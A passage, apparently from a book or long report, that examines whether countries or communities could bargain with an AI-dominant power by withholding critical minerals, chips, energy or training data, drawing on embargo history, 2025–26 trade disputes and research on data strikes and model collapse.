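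A share in the power's decisions would be worth more to outsiders than a promise of support. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that European elites in the nineteenth century gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution and a promise of higher spending on the poor would not have been believed. The elites could have cancelled the spending once the danger had passed, whereas the vote gave poorer people a way to protect their gains. Outsiders could ask for something similar, such as seats on the body that controls the most powerful AI systems, but they would need to ask while the power still had something to lose by refusing.

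## What export bans and supply data show about minerals, chips and energy

AI runs on physical equipment, and no country makes all of it. Data centers need chips, copper and steady electricity, and robots need motors and batteries. A few countries produce most of the world's supply of some of these goods, so they could try to withhold them from an AI-dominant power. Governments have tried this with cotton, oil and metals. Their attempts suggest that a supplier can gain a lot of leverage for a year or two, but much less once the buyer has had time to adjust.

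### Where the ore is and who refines it

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, a few of which go into the strongest permanent magnets. The motors in robots and electric cars use these magnets, as do many wind turbines. Despite the name, the metals are fairly common in the earth's crust. China has about half of the known reserves and mined 69 percent of the world's output in 2025, according to US Geological Survey (USGS) figures cited in *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026).

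China's share is larger at the later stages, refining and manufacturing. The top refiner handled 85 percent of rare earths in 2025, down from over 90 percent in 2023, according to *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly rich countries that import oil. China makes almost 95 percent of magnets, up from about half two decades ago, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026).

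| Stage | Leading supplier | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth reserves | China | 50% |
| Rare-earth mining | China | 69% |
| Rare-earth refining | China | 85% |
| Permanent magnets | China | 95% |
| Raw gallium | China | 99% |
| Cobalt mining | Democratic Republic of the Congo | 76% |
| Cobalt refining | China | over 75% |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |

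A country that cannot refine its ore gains little leverage from it. Brazil has 21 million tons of rare-earth reserves, more than any country except China, but it mined only about 2,000 tons in 2025. The United States mined 51,000 tons and still imported two-thirds of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA examined, with an average share of 70 percent.

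Gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics, shows how little of a mineral a country may need. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), the United States used about 19 tons in 2025, and the gallium metal it imported cost about $15 million. Producers get most gallium as a by-product of refining aluminum ore. China banned all gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. Over the next year, American imports of the metal more than doubled, and their average price rose by about 30 percent. The source of the extra metal is unclear, but traders can buy Chinese gallium in a third country and resell it. The ban may have caused more inconvenience than the metal imports suggest, since imports of gallium arsenide wafers, a more finished product, fell by a quarter.

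AI companies are also small buyers of most minerals. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, citing the IEA, says that data center growth to 2030 will require amounts equal to about 2 percent of 2024 world demand for copper, 3 percent for rare earths and 11 percent for gallium. In a shortage, companies as rich as Google or Microsoft could outbid most other users, and carmakers would run short first.

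Large numbers of robots would need far more. A humanoid robot is estimated to need up to about three kilograms of magnets, so a billion robots would take roughly ten years of current world magnet output. Magnet shortages can delay production even when few robots are being built. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese controls on magnets were holding up production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

Energy is a smaller problem for the two leading AI countries. The United States produces more energy than it uses, and China generates most of its electricity from its own coal, rivers, wind and sun. Both could run short of grid connections, and the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that this could delay around 20 percent of the data center capacity planned for construction by 2030. A large expansion of nuclear power would make them more dependent on other countries, because three countries mine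 almost three-quarters of the world's uranium.

### Chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by one or a few suppliers that others cannot quickly replace. The most advanced chips pass through at least two. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which cost well over $100 million each.

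"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments exploit chokepoints in global networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012, for example, after pressure from the United States, the European Union ordered SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, to disconnect Iranian banks.

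The country where a hub is located may not be the one that controls it in practice. ASML and TSMC are both chokepoints outside the United States, but so far they have mostly served American policy. ASML's machines contain a light source made in California, and TSMC uses American equipment and software. The United States persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2020 it stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei by restricting the use of American technology to make them.

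Could Taiwan or the Netherlands use them against the United States? Replacing either company would take years. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to machines that made commercial chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. Seizing the factories would also be difficult. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its plants unable to operate, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

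Taiwan has been making concessions, even though the smallest-cost rule implies that it should be able to extract a great deal. It relies on American weapons to deter China, and the United States is a major market for its exports. In January 2026 the United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American factories. Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026) reports that TSMC added another $100 billion in December. PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump was due to attend the groundbreaking in Arizona.

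Taiwan is thus helping the United States depend less on it, in return for lower tariffs and, it hopes, protection. Reducing that dependence will take a long time. American technology companies still rely heavily on advanced chips made in Taiwan, according to a New York Times report summarized by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片* (2026). TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four years from groundbreaking to mass production, around twice as long as the company usually needs in Taiwan.

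### The embargoes of 1861, 1973 and 2010

Suppliers with a large share of a market have tried to use it for political ends before. Three of the best-known attempts had very different results:

| Embargo | Supplier's share | Price rise | Arrival of substitutes | Concession won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confederate cotton, 1861 | Nearly 80% of Britain's raw cotton | About fourfold by 1864 | Partial after one to three years | None of importance |
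| Arab oil, 1973–74 | About 40% of oil output outside the communist countries | About fourfold in three months | Rerouting within weeks, new fields after several years | Diplomatic support and American mediation |
| Chinese rare earths, 1–2 months in 2010 | Over 90% of world output | About tenfold by mid-2011 | Savings within months, new mines after two to three years | Release of a ship's captain, for disputed reasons |

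Southern leaders in the American Civil War expected Britain to recognize the Confederacy because its mills needed their cotton. The Confederate government never formally banned exports, but planters and local committees held back most of the 1861 crop. But British merchants had full warehouses after two very large harvests, so the shortage did not cause serious hardship until 1862, when cotton imports fell to less than half of their 1860 level. By that winter, nearly half a million people in the textile districts were living on relief.

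Britain still did not recognize the Confederacy. Intervention could have meant war with the United States, which might have invaded Canada and attacked British shipping. Doing without American cotton hurt Britain, but less than such a war would have. Mills bought more from India, Egypt and Brazil, and by 1864 imports had recovered to about two-thirds of the prewar level. The embargo also did lasting harm to the Confederacy, which gave up the chance to sell a whole crop while the Union's naval blockade was weak. By the time it badly needed the money, the blockade was much tighter.

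The Arab oil producers did better in October 1973. They cut production and banned sales to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel, then at war with Egypt and Syria. The ban itself had little effect, since oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and non-Arab oil to the two countries. The production cuts mattered more because they reduced the supply for everybody. By December the world outside the communist countries was short of about 9 percent of its oil.

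Within weeks the European Community and Japan issued statements more favorable to the Arab side. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, arranged a limited Israeli withdrawal from near the Suez Canal, partly because of the embargo. But Israel still held nearly all the land it had captured in 1967 when the producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974. The producers gained much more financially than politically. High prices lasted for more than a decade, until oil from Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea, along with more efficient cars and power stations, helped bring them down in 1986.

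In September 2010, the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. China's shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped, though China denied having ordered an embargo. China supplied more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, Markets, and Rare Commodities*), and Japan's car and electronics industries depended on them. Japan backed down within four days, but the embargo lasted another five weeks, according to UnHerd (2025).

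A shortage of rare earths probably did not force Japan to give way, because four days is too short for one to stop many factories. China also arrested four Japanese citizens on spying charges, canceled cultural exchanges and discouraged tourism, according to Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy*, written at the time. Japan may have given way to the combined pressure, or to the fear of what a longer embargo would do.

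The embargo itself did much less damage than China's market share would suggest. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose the episode because it looked like a best case for a sanction, with a near-monopolist cutting off a customer that badly needed its product. They traced what companies did at each step and found many adjustments that kept the cost to Japan low. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* describes several. Chinese miners smuggled ore out through neighboring countries, oil refineries used other catalysts, and magnet makers changed their alloys to use less rare earth. Prices rose steeply until the summer of 2011, largely because China had also cut export quotas for all countries, and then fell.

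Foreign companies also responded by developing new technology. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* argues that restrictions like China's can prompt enough innovation abroad to help the industries they were meant to harm.

But the market's adjustment did not end the dependence on China. Once prices fell, new producers elsewhere struggled, and the company that had reopened America's main rare-earth mine went bankrupt in 2015. Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian producer, and supported it through the years of low prices, but most other governments lost interest. When China restricted exports again, fifteen years after its first restrictions, it still refined most of the world's rare earths.

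### China's rare-earth controls of 2025 and 2026

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths. They included dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. The requirement applied to all foreign buyers, so Americans could not get around it simply by buying from someone else. Several carmakers slowed or stopped production within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

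The United States had raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China had responded with tariffs of 125 percent. In May they temporarily lowered these to 30 and 10 percent. When China was still slow to issue the licenses, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software, ethane and jet engine parts to China. After further talks in London in June, China promised to speed up the licenses, and the United States lifted the new restrictions.

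In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China replied on October 9 by widening its own controls much further. It added five more rare earths to them and claimed the right to require licenses for goods made in other countries if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. The United States had long used similar rules for chips. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

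He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended its new blacklist rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs on China from 20 to 10 percent. The American government announced that China would issue general licenses that would effectively end the April controls. USGS's *Yttrium* (2026) reports that those controls were still in force in December 2025, though selected exporters had begun to receive the licenses. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that they remained in force a year later.

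The suspension was due to run out on November 10, 2026. On November 9, China's commerce ministry extended it to January 10, 2027, with almost no explanation, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes this as part of a wider extension of the truce by both governments. Later that month, China also extended to January 27 the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept its ban on sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

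Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The United States wanted China to ease its curbs on rare earths, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention them. Rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to keep its promises "step by step", because delivering everything at once would leave it with nothing to hold back.

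The controls helped China resist tariffs that most other countries had to accept, and one analyst quoted by AsiaOne said that China had also won an easing of the American technology embargo. But much of what the United States gave up in 2025 consisted of measures it had introduced only weeks or months before. It also continued to limit China's access to chips, and a new American rule further restricting sales of advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

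The IEA estimates that fully enforcing the October controls could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. This is the value of the cars, electronics and other goods that contain rare earths or depend on them. The actual loss would be smaller because manufacturers would draw on stocks, redesign products and pay smugglers. A long cutoff could still have caused a serious recession, which is presumably why neither government let one happen.

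### Nexperia and Congo's cobalt

Cheap parts can be chokepoints too. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent company, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and control car parts such as lights and windows. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the parent company was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who had founded the parent company.

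China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its products to China for packaging and testing. Honda cut production in North America, and other carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. China began to allow exports for civilian use after Trump and Xi's October meeting, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order. The dispute between the company's European and Chinese sides continued, and the European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

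The Dutch government took legal control of a company but gained no control over its most important plant. An AI-dominant power would face the same problem if it took over a firm whose factories and engineers were abroad, although, unlike the Dutch government, it could try to take those as well.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a much weaker country than China. It mines around 76 percent of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries and jet engines, and refines almost none of it, according to Langford. In February 2025 it stopped exporting cobalt because prices had collapsed. In October it replaced the ban with quotas that allow 96,600 tons a year in 2026 and 2027, less than half its previous output. Cobalt prices rose around 130 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, which the IEA attributes largely to these restrictions.

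So a poor country can move a world market if it has most of the ore. Congo asked only for a better price, which buyers could pay without much trouble. The higher price may be harder to keep, because many battery makers have already switched to designs without cobalt and higher prices encourage others to follow. Chinese companies own many of the largest mines, so part of the gain goes to them. It is also uncertain how much will reach the miners and villagers of the cobalt districts, who have seen little of the earlier profits.

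Congo has also tried to exchange minerals for protection. In December 2025 it signed an agreement to give American companies better access to its minerals, alongside a US-arranged peace deal with Rwanda. Within a week, rebels backed by Rwanda captured the Congolese city of Uvira. After American pressure, they said they were withdrawing, which suggests that the agreement brought Congo some help but not reliable protection.

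### How long it takes to replace a supplier

Replacing China as the main supplier of rare earths would be slow, but cheap compared with a long cutoff. The IEA estimates that diversified supply chains would require around $60 billion of investment over ten years, or $6 billion a year. That is about a thousandth of the value of the yearly production it considers at risk.

Other suppliers have higher costs, but buyers can afford to pay them. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that refineries outside the leading countries cost between 20 percent and over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to operate. But even if rare-earth prices tripled, the price of a car would rise by only 0.1 percent. In July 2025 the American government guaranteed the country's main rare-earth producer at least $110 a kilogram for the mixture of metals used in most magnets. That was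 about 60 percent above the year's average market price, according to Johnston's figures, but a small expense for a government with a $7 trillion budget.

Stockpiling is even cheaper. According to the IEA, countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. This would protect them from short disruptions and give them time to build refineries. They had not already built these stockpiles, probably more because of their priorities than because it was difficult.

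Time and skill are the main obstacles. China banned the export of rare-earth refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for an important step in making heat-resistant magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. New refineries also need a long period of adjustment before their product is pure enough. If projects open on schedule, the IEA expects the top refiner's share of rare earths to fall to 70 percent by 2035, which would still be very high.

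### What automation would change

Advanced AI would probably weaken this kind of leverage most where it depends on knowledge. A refiner's advantage is largely know-how about temperatures, solvents and impurities, which AI could help a newcomer work out with fewer failed attempts. AI could also find ways to use less of a scarce metal, or none, as engineers did more slowly after 2010.

Robots could also make poor ores worth mining by lowering the cost of labor in mines and refineries, though they wouldn't necessarily lower the cost of energy, chemicals or cleanup. American deposits of bauxite, the ore from which most gallium comes, contain too much silica to be mined profitably at present. Some American zinc ores hold up to 50 parts per million of gallium, which nobody recovers. The world's bauxite contains over a million tons of gallium, more than a thousand times what producers extract in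 a year, so the metal is scarce only because few refineries collect it.

Scrap is another source of metal that a rich country already has. Recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35 percent by 2050, according to the IEA, and robots that could take apart old motors cheaply might raise this figure. But a fast-growing economy can't meet its demand from scrap alone, because the products it threw away ten years ago contain much less metal than it needs today. If automation made the economy grow several times faster, recycling would cover a smaller share of demand.

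Faster growth would also make some minerals more valuable. The IEA already projects that mines will supply about 25 percent less copper than the world needs in 2035, and it expects a similar gap for cobalt. Substitutes exist for many uses of both metals, but AI cannot create large deposits in a country that lacks them. Gallium and germanium are by-products of aluminum and zinc plants, and higher prices for them do little to increase those plants' output, so producing more of them requires new recovery equipment.

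Building takes time even with unlimited labor. A new mine has typically taken about 16 years to go from discovery to first production, though construction took only four or five of those years. AI could shorten the search and the planning, and a government could waive permits. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that much of the delay in building chip plants in a new country comes from a lack of trained workers and local suppliers. Robots could work around the clock, but they would still have to dig shafts, let concrete set and test equipment in sequence. A power that suddenly lost a vital supply would therefore probably face at least a year or two of shortage.

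### From rivals to a dominant power

The embargoes of the last two centuries mostly involved states that could hurt each other in several ways. China could restrict rare earths in 2025 partly because the United States had no realistic way to seize its refineries. If a much weaker country embargoed an AI-dominant power, seizure would be a serious possibility. The weaker country would also lose most of its customers if the dominant power accounted for most of the world's demand, whereas China could keep selling to its own factories.

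Embargoed countries have usually had help from countries outside the dispute. Japan got smuggled Chinese ore, and Britain got Indian cotton. A dominant power that many countries feared might find fewer willing sellers, but each country would gain by selling secretly, and the power could offer one of them a very high price. OPEC members have often broken their quotas for smaller rewards.

Dominance would also last longer than an embargo. A power that expected to depend on a foreign refiner for decades would have good reason to build its own refinery, and the money to do it. Over ten or twenty years, suppliers such as China and TSMC, whose position depends on skill and investment, would therefore lose much of their leverage. Owners of rare deposits would keep theirs longer, but only if they could make the deposits hard to seize.

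### Data centers in the Gulf

Land with cheap power is easier to find than rare ore. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would house data centers for American companies. The UAE offered energy, capital and quick permission to build, and wanted chips in return. It could import them only with an American license, and it also had to promise to invest in American data centers. Six months later the United States authorized an Emirati company and a Saudi company to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

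The United States had most of the bargaining power here because it controlled the chips. It could build data centers in Texas or Canada instead, though perhaps more slowly, while the Emirates had no comparable source of advanced chips. Data centers far from home are also harder to protect. In March 2026, during the war on Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain.

The same war showed that a country can cause shortages of things it does not produce. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz interrupted a route that carries half of the world's seaborne sulfur. Refiners turn sulfur into sulfuric acid, which they use to process copper, cobalt and rare earths. China restricted exports of the acid in May, and the IEA reports that the acid became the largest cost in processing some minerals.

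### Venezuelan oil and Greenland in 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked targets in Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said that the United States would run the country for the time being and that American companies would repair its oil industry. He had earlier demanded that Venezuela return oil assets it had nationalized, which he described as stolen.

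Three days later, Trump announced that Venezuela's interim authorities would hand over between 30 and 50 million barrels of oil. The United States would sell it at the market price, and he would control the proceeds. An executive order of January 9 described the money as Venezuela's property, held by the American government on its behalf. The first sale brought in about $500 million. The United States decided who bought the oil and how Venezuela could use the income, but it did not simply keep the oil.

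The raid took a few hours, but Venezuela's oil production can't recover that quickly. The country claims the world's largest reserves but was pumping only about a million barrels a day, less than a third of its late-1990s output. When Trump asked oil executives to invest, the head of ExxonMobil told him that the country was "uninvestable" without major legal and commercial changes. Even with an overwhelming military advantage, the United States preferred to use local collaborators, leaving most of Maduro's government in place under his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, and giving her orders from Washington. Robots might remove the need for Venezuelan oil workers, but the rusted pipelines and refineries would still need replacing.

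Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, was a more difficult target. Trump had said for years that the United States needed the island for its security. On January 17 he announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries, starting at 10 percent and rising to 25 percent in June, until they agreed to the "complete and total purchase" of Greenland. The leaders of Denmark and Greenland refused to sell. Four days later, Trump said that he would not use force, dropped the tariffs and announced that he and the head of NATO had outlined an agreement on Arctic security. At that point the United States had not bought or taken any territory.

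Greenland's minerals were a weak reason for the United States to want the island. According to Johnston, Greenland has 1.5 million tons of rare-earth reserves, less than the 1.9 million tons in the United States, and it produced none in 2025. Much of the island has no roads, and the ore would still need a refinery. A 1951 treaty already allowed American forces to operate there. The United States could therefore get most of what it said it needed without owning the island.

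Greenland's 57,000 people could not have stopped an invasion, but Denmark's allies could help deter one. Several sent small numbers of troops to the island, and the European Union considered tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. American share prices fell sharply on January 20, the day before Trump changed course. He did not say that any of this influenced him, but the allies' actions and the market fall probably did more to protect Greenland than anything Greenlanders could have withheld from the United States.

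## What experiments show about the need for foreign training data

AI systems learn from what people have written, photographed and done, and many of those people live outside the country that builds the systems. If an AI-dominant power still needed new data from them, they might be able to bargain with that data, as a country bargains with ore. But data is easy to copy, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. Experiments suggest that a general refusal to supply data would do little harm to the largest AI systems. Knowledge of particular languages and places is harder to replace, though a dominant power might not want much of it.

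### What people supply and what companies have already copied

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text by training on trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Companies then pay people to rate the models' answers or write good ones. Once a product is on sale, companies can see from usage records which answers people accept and which they correct. Robots and self-driving cars also need sensor data, such as video of streets and kitchens.

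| What people supply | What companies already have | What people could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | Much of the public web and millions of books | New writing, private archives, unrecorded speech |
| Ratings and demonstrations | Whatever workers have supplied so far | Future work |
| Records of use | Past conversations and clicks | Future use of the product |
| Sensor data | Street and satellite images, driving video | New recordings, especially indoors |

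Old text keeps most of its value as training data, since a grammar book from 1990 still teaches grammar, but street video becomes less useful as roads and signs change. Demonstrations seem especially important for robots, since Figure's humanoids did far worse at housework without the company's data on human behavior.

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that paying people even modest wages to write a model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Companies don't have to pay this to replace the text they already have, because the writers can't take it back.

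### Data strikes

Several writers had proposed that the public could strike against technology companies by withholding data. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated such strikes using a standard recommender, a program that predicts which movies each person will like. The simulations used two versions of a public collection of movie ratings, one with 1 million ratings from about 6,000 people and the other with 20 million ratings. The researchers deleted the ratings of random groups of between 0.01 and 99 percent of the users and trained the recommender on the rest. Strikers could keep using the service, but it ranked movies for them by average rating instead of by their own tastes.

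The table shows how much of the benefit of personal recommendations disappeared when 30 percent of users went on strike. That turnout is plausible because surveys in Europe and the United States found that about 30 percent of consumers had boycotted or favored a product for political reasons.

| | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit lost across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
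| Benefit lost by people who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the smaller collection, a strike by 37.5 percent of users made the recommender no better than a method from 1999. On the larger one, the strikers bore most of the loss, because enough users with similar tastes did not strike. It took a strike by 77 percent of users to hurt non-strikers as much as a strike by 30 percent did on the smaller collection.

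Losing customers hurt the service far more than losing their data. With everyone taking part, the recommender found 77.4 percent of the movies that users rated highly. This fell to 76.7 percent when 30 percent of users withheld their data, and to 53.9 percent when the same share left the service. Even the smaller drop could cost a company a lot of money, since Netflix has valued its personal recommendations at about $1 billion a year.

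When people with unusual tastes withhold their data, they mostly hurt others like themselves. When half of the users under 18 went on strike, the other half lost about nine times as much accuracy as older users did. Vincent and his co-authors suggest that language groups might be an extreme case. If so, Hausa speakers who withheld their data would make AI worse in Hausa but hardly change it in English, so an English-speaking power would have little reason to make concessions.

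*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020), a later framework, adds two tactics. People can poison data by supplying false or misleading examples, or they can give their data to a competitor. In studies the paper cites, corrupting 3 percent of the training data or less was enough to change how a system classified things. But if a company detects the bad data and deletes it, poisoning has no more effect than withholding the data would. Giving data to a competitor works best when the competitor is small, since the first data a system gets improves it most. An AI-dominant power would have no close competitors for people to give their data to.

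The framework also covers deleting old data, which requires a legal right to deletion and a way to make companies retrain their models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models trained on them. Foreigners would need the dominant power's own regulators to do something similar for them.

### Withholding text from language models

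Experiments on movie recommenders may be a poor guide to language models. A recommender needs a user's own ratings to make good recommendations for that user, so someone who joins a data strike withholds data that nobody else can supply. A language model can answer a person's questions without having been trained on anything she wrote, and the facts in her writing may also appear on thousands of other pages.

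Since mid-2023, many websites have asked AI companies not to copy their pages with automated programs called crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a developer would lose by respecting those requests. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking the main AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one.

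The model's average score on ten tests of general knowledge was 42.5 percent when it was trained with the blocked sites and 42.8 percent without them. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well left the score at 42.6 percent. Other sites had republished many of the articles or reported the same facts. However, the model knew noticeably less about medicine without the large medical publishers.

The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may learn more from rare sources. A country that refused to publish anything openly would also withhold material different from what the sites in this test held. But it would have leverage only if it withheld material that other sites did not duplicate, such as the medical journals.

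### Training AI on text written by AI

A power that could no longer get new human text might have its AI write more. This risks "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Rare things are lost first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 10,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. The phrase has a 37 percent chance of appearing in none of them, in which case the successor never learns it. A phrase ten times as common has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being lost.

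Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, and later generations trained only on machine-written text scored 20 to 28 points worse. Later models also produced some text that the original would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

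Nobody has to throw away the original data, though. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new machine-written data to it. Replacing it made language models steadily worse, while adding to it left them as good as before or slightly better. They also proved a similar result for a much simpler statistical model. If *c* is the error of the first generation, then after *n* generations:

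*error when replacing data = c × n*

*error when adding data ≤ c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)*

After ten generations, replacing the data gives an error of 10*c*, while adding to it gives an error of at most 1.55*c*. The error from adding data never exceeds 1.65*c*, however many generations follow.

The experiment shows that keeping the original text prevents collapse. That text was a set of children's stories written by OpenAI's models, so the experiment does not quite show that human text prevents collapse. In a related experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when the old data was kept, and the models stopped producing rare details such as glasses.

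Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on companies deleting their old data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with accumulated data, so this is not an independent assessment of them. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more alarmed and write that even a small share of synthetic (machine-made) data can start a decline that is nearly impossible to reverse. The two papers disagree less about the remedy, since Xie and Hu also recommend keeping real data, which the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the standard precaution.

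Machine-written text can make human text more useful for training. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third machine-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and machine-written textbooks alone were notably worse. So human text is still important, but a company can use the text it already has.

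The remaining problem is whatever that text covers poorly. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that synthetic data could improve a model's stronger skills at math word problems while its weaker ones got worse. Jarvis and colleagues expect something similar for languages with little text online, where there can easily be more machine-written text than real text. They add that these communities can least afford to collect more real data. Refusing to supply it would therefore hurt them more than it would hurt a dominant power.

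### Tasks that a computer can check

Models can learn some skills with few human examples beyond the text they were first trained on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can test a program by running it and can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the proof-checking language Lean, so no person has to grade the answers.

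People used to write most of the tasks, which is slow. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites a project that needed five months of human effort to produce them. It has one model invent the tasks and the means of checking them while another model tries to solve them, and the two take turns learning. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common formula for rewarding the model that invents the tasks:

*reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed*

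The formula applies only if some attempts succeed and some fail. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six of eight earns 0.25. The inventor therefore learns to set difficult but solvable problems, which get harder as the solver improves. *CompassPlay* proposes a different reward, based on how each task changes the solver.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model both to create puzzles and to solve them. The model writes short programs, then tries to predict a program's output or work out what the program does from a few examples. Running the program checks each answer. Without using any human-written puzzles, the model outscored comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them. But it had already learned from a huge amount of human text, so "zero data" refers only to the additional training.

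This method has helped AI reach research level in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to apply to the knowledge that colonial interpreters and tax collectors had. No program can check whether a joke will offend people in Kano, whether a district chief will keep a promise, or whether a track is passable after rain. The answer has to come from local people or sensors, and it may change by the next month.

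*The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested roughly 80 models on cultural knowledge. The models were consistently more proficient in English, but once the study adjusted for this, nearly all could access knowledge about a place better in the local language. Some of what they know about local life therefore seems to be tied to local-language text, which an English-speaking power could not fully replace with more English text.

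How much local knowledge matters depends on what the power wants from a region. A company that sells a medical chatbot in northern Nigeria needs to know how people there describe their symptoms. A power that wants only a mine needs to know the geology and something about the people living nearby. A power that wants nothing from the region loses little by not having local knowledge.

### Māori recordings

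Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has tried to keep control of this kind of knowledge. In 2018 it got about 2,500 people to read Māori sentences aloud, and they recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It also turned down an American company that wanted to buy recordings, and wrote a license that limits its data to uses that benefit Māori. The New Zealand government later gave the project NZ$13 million over seven years.

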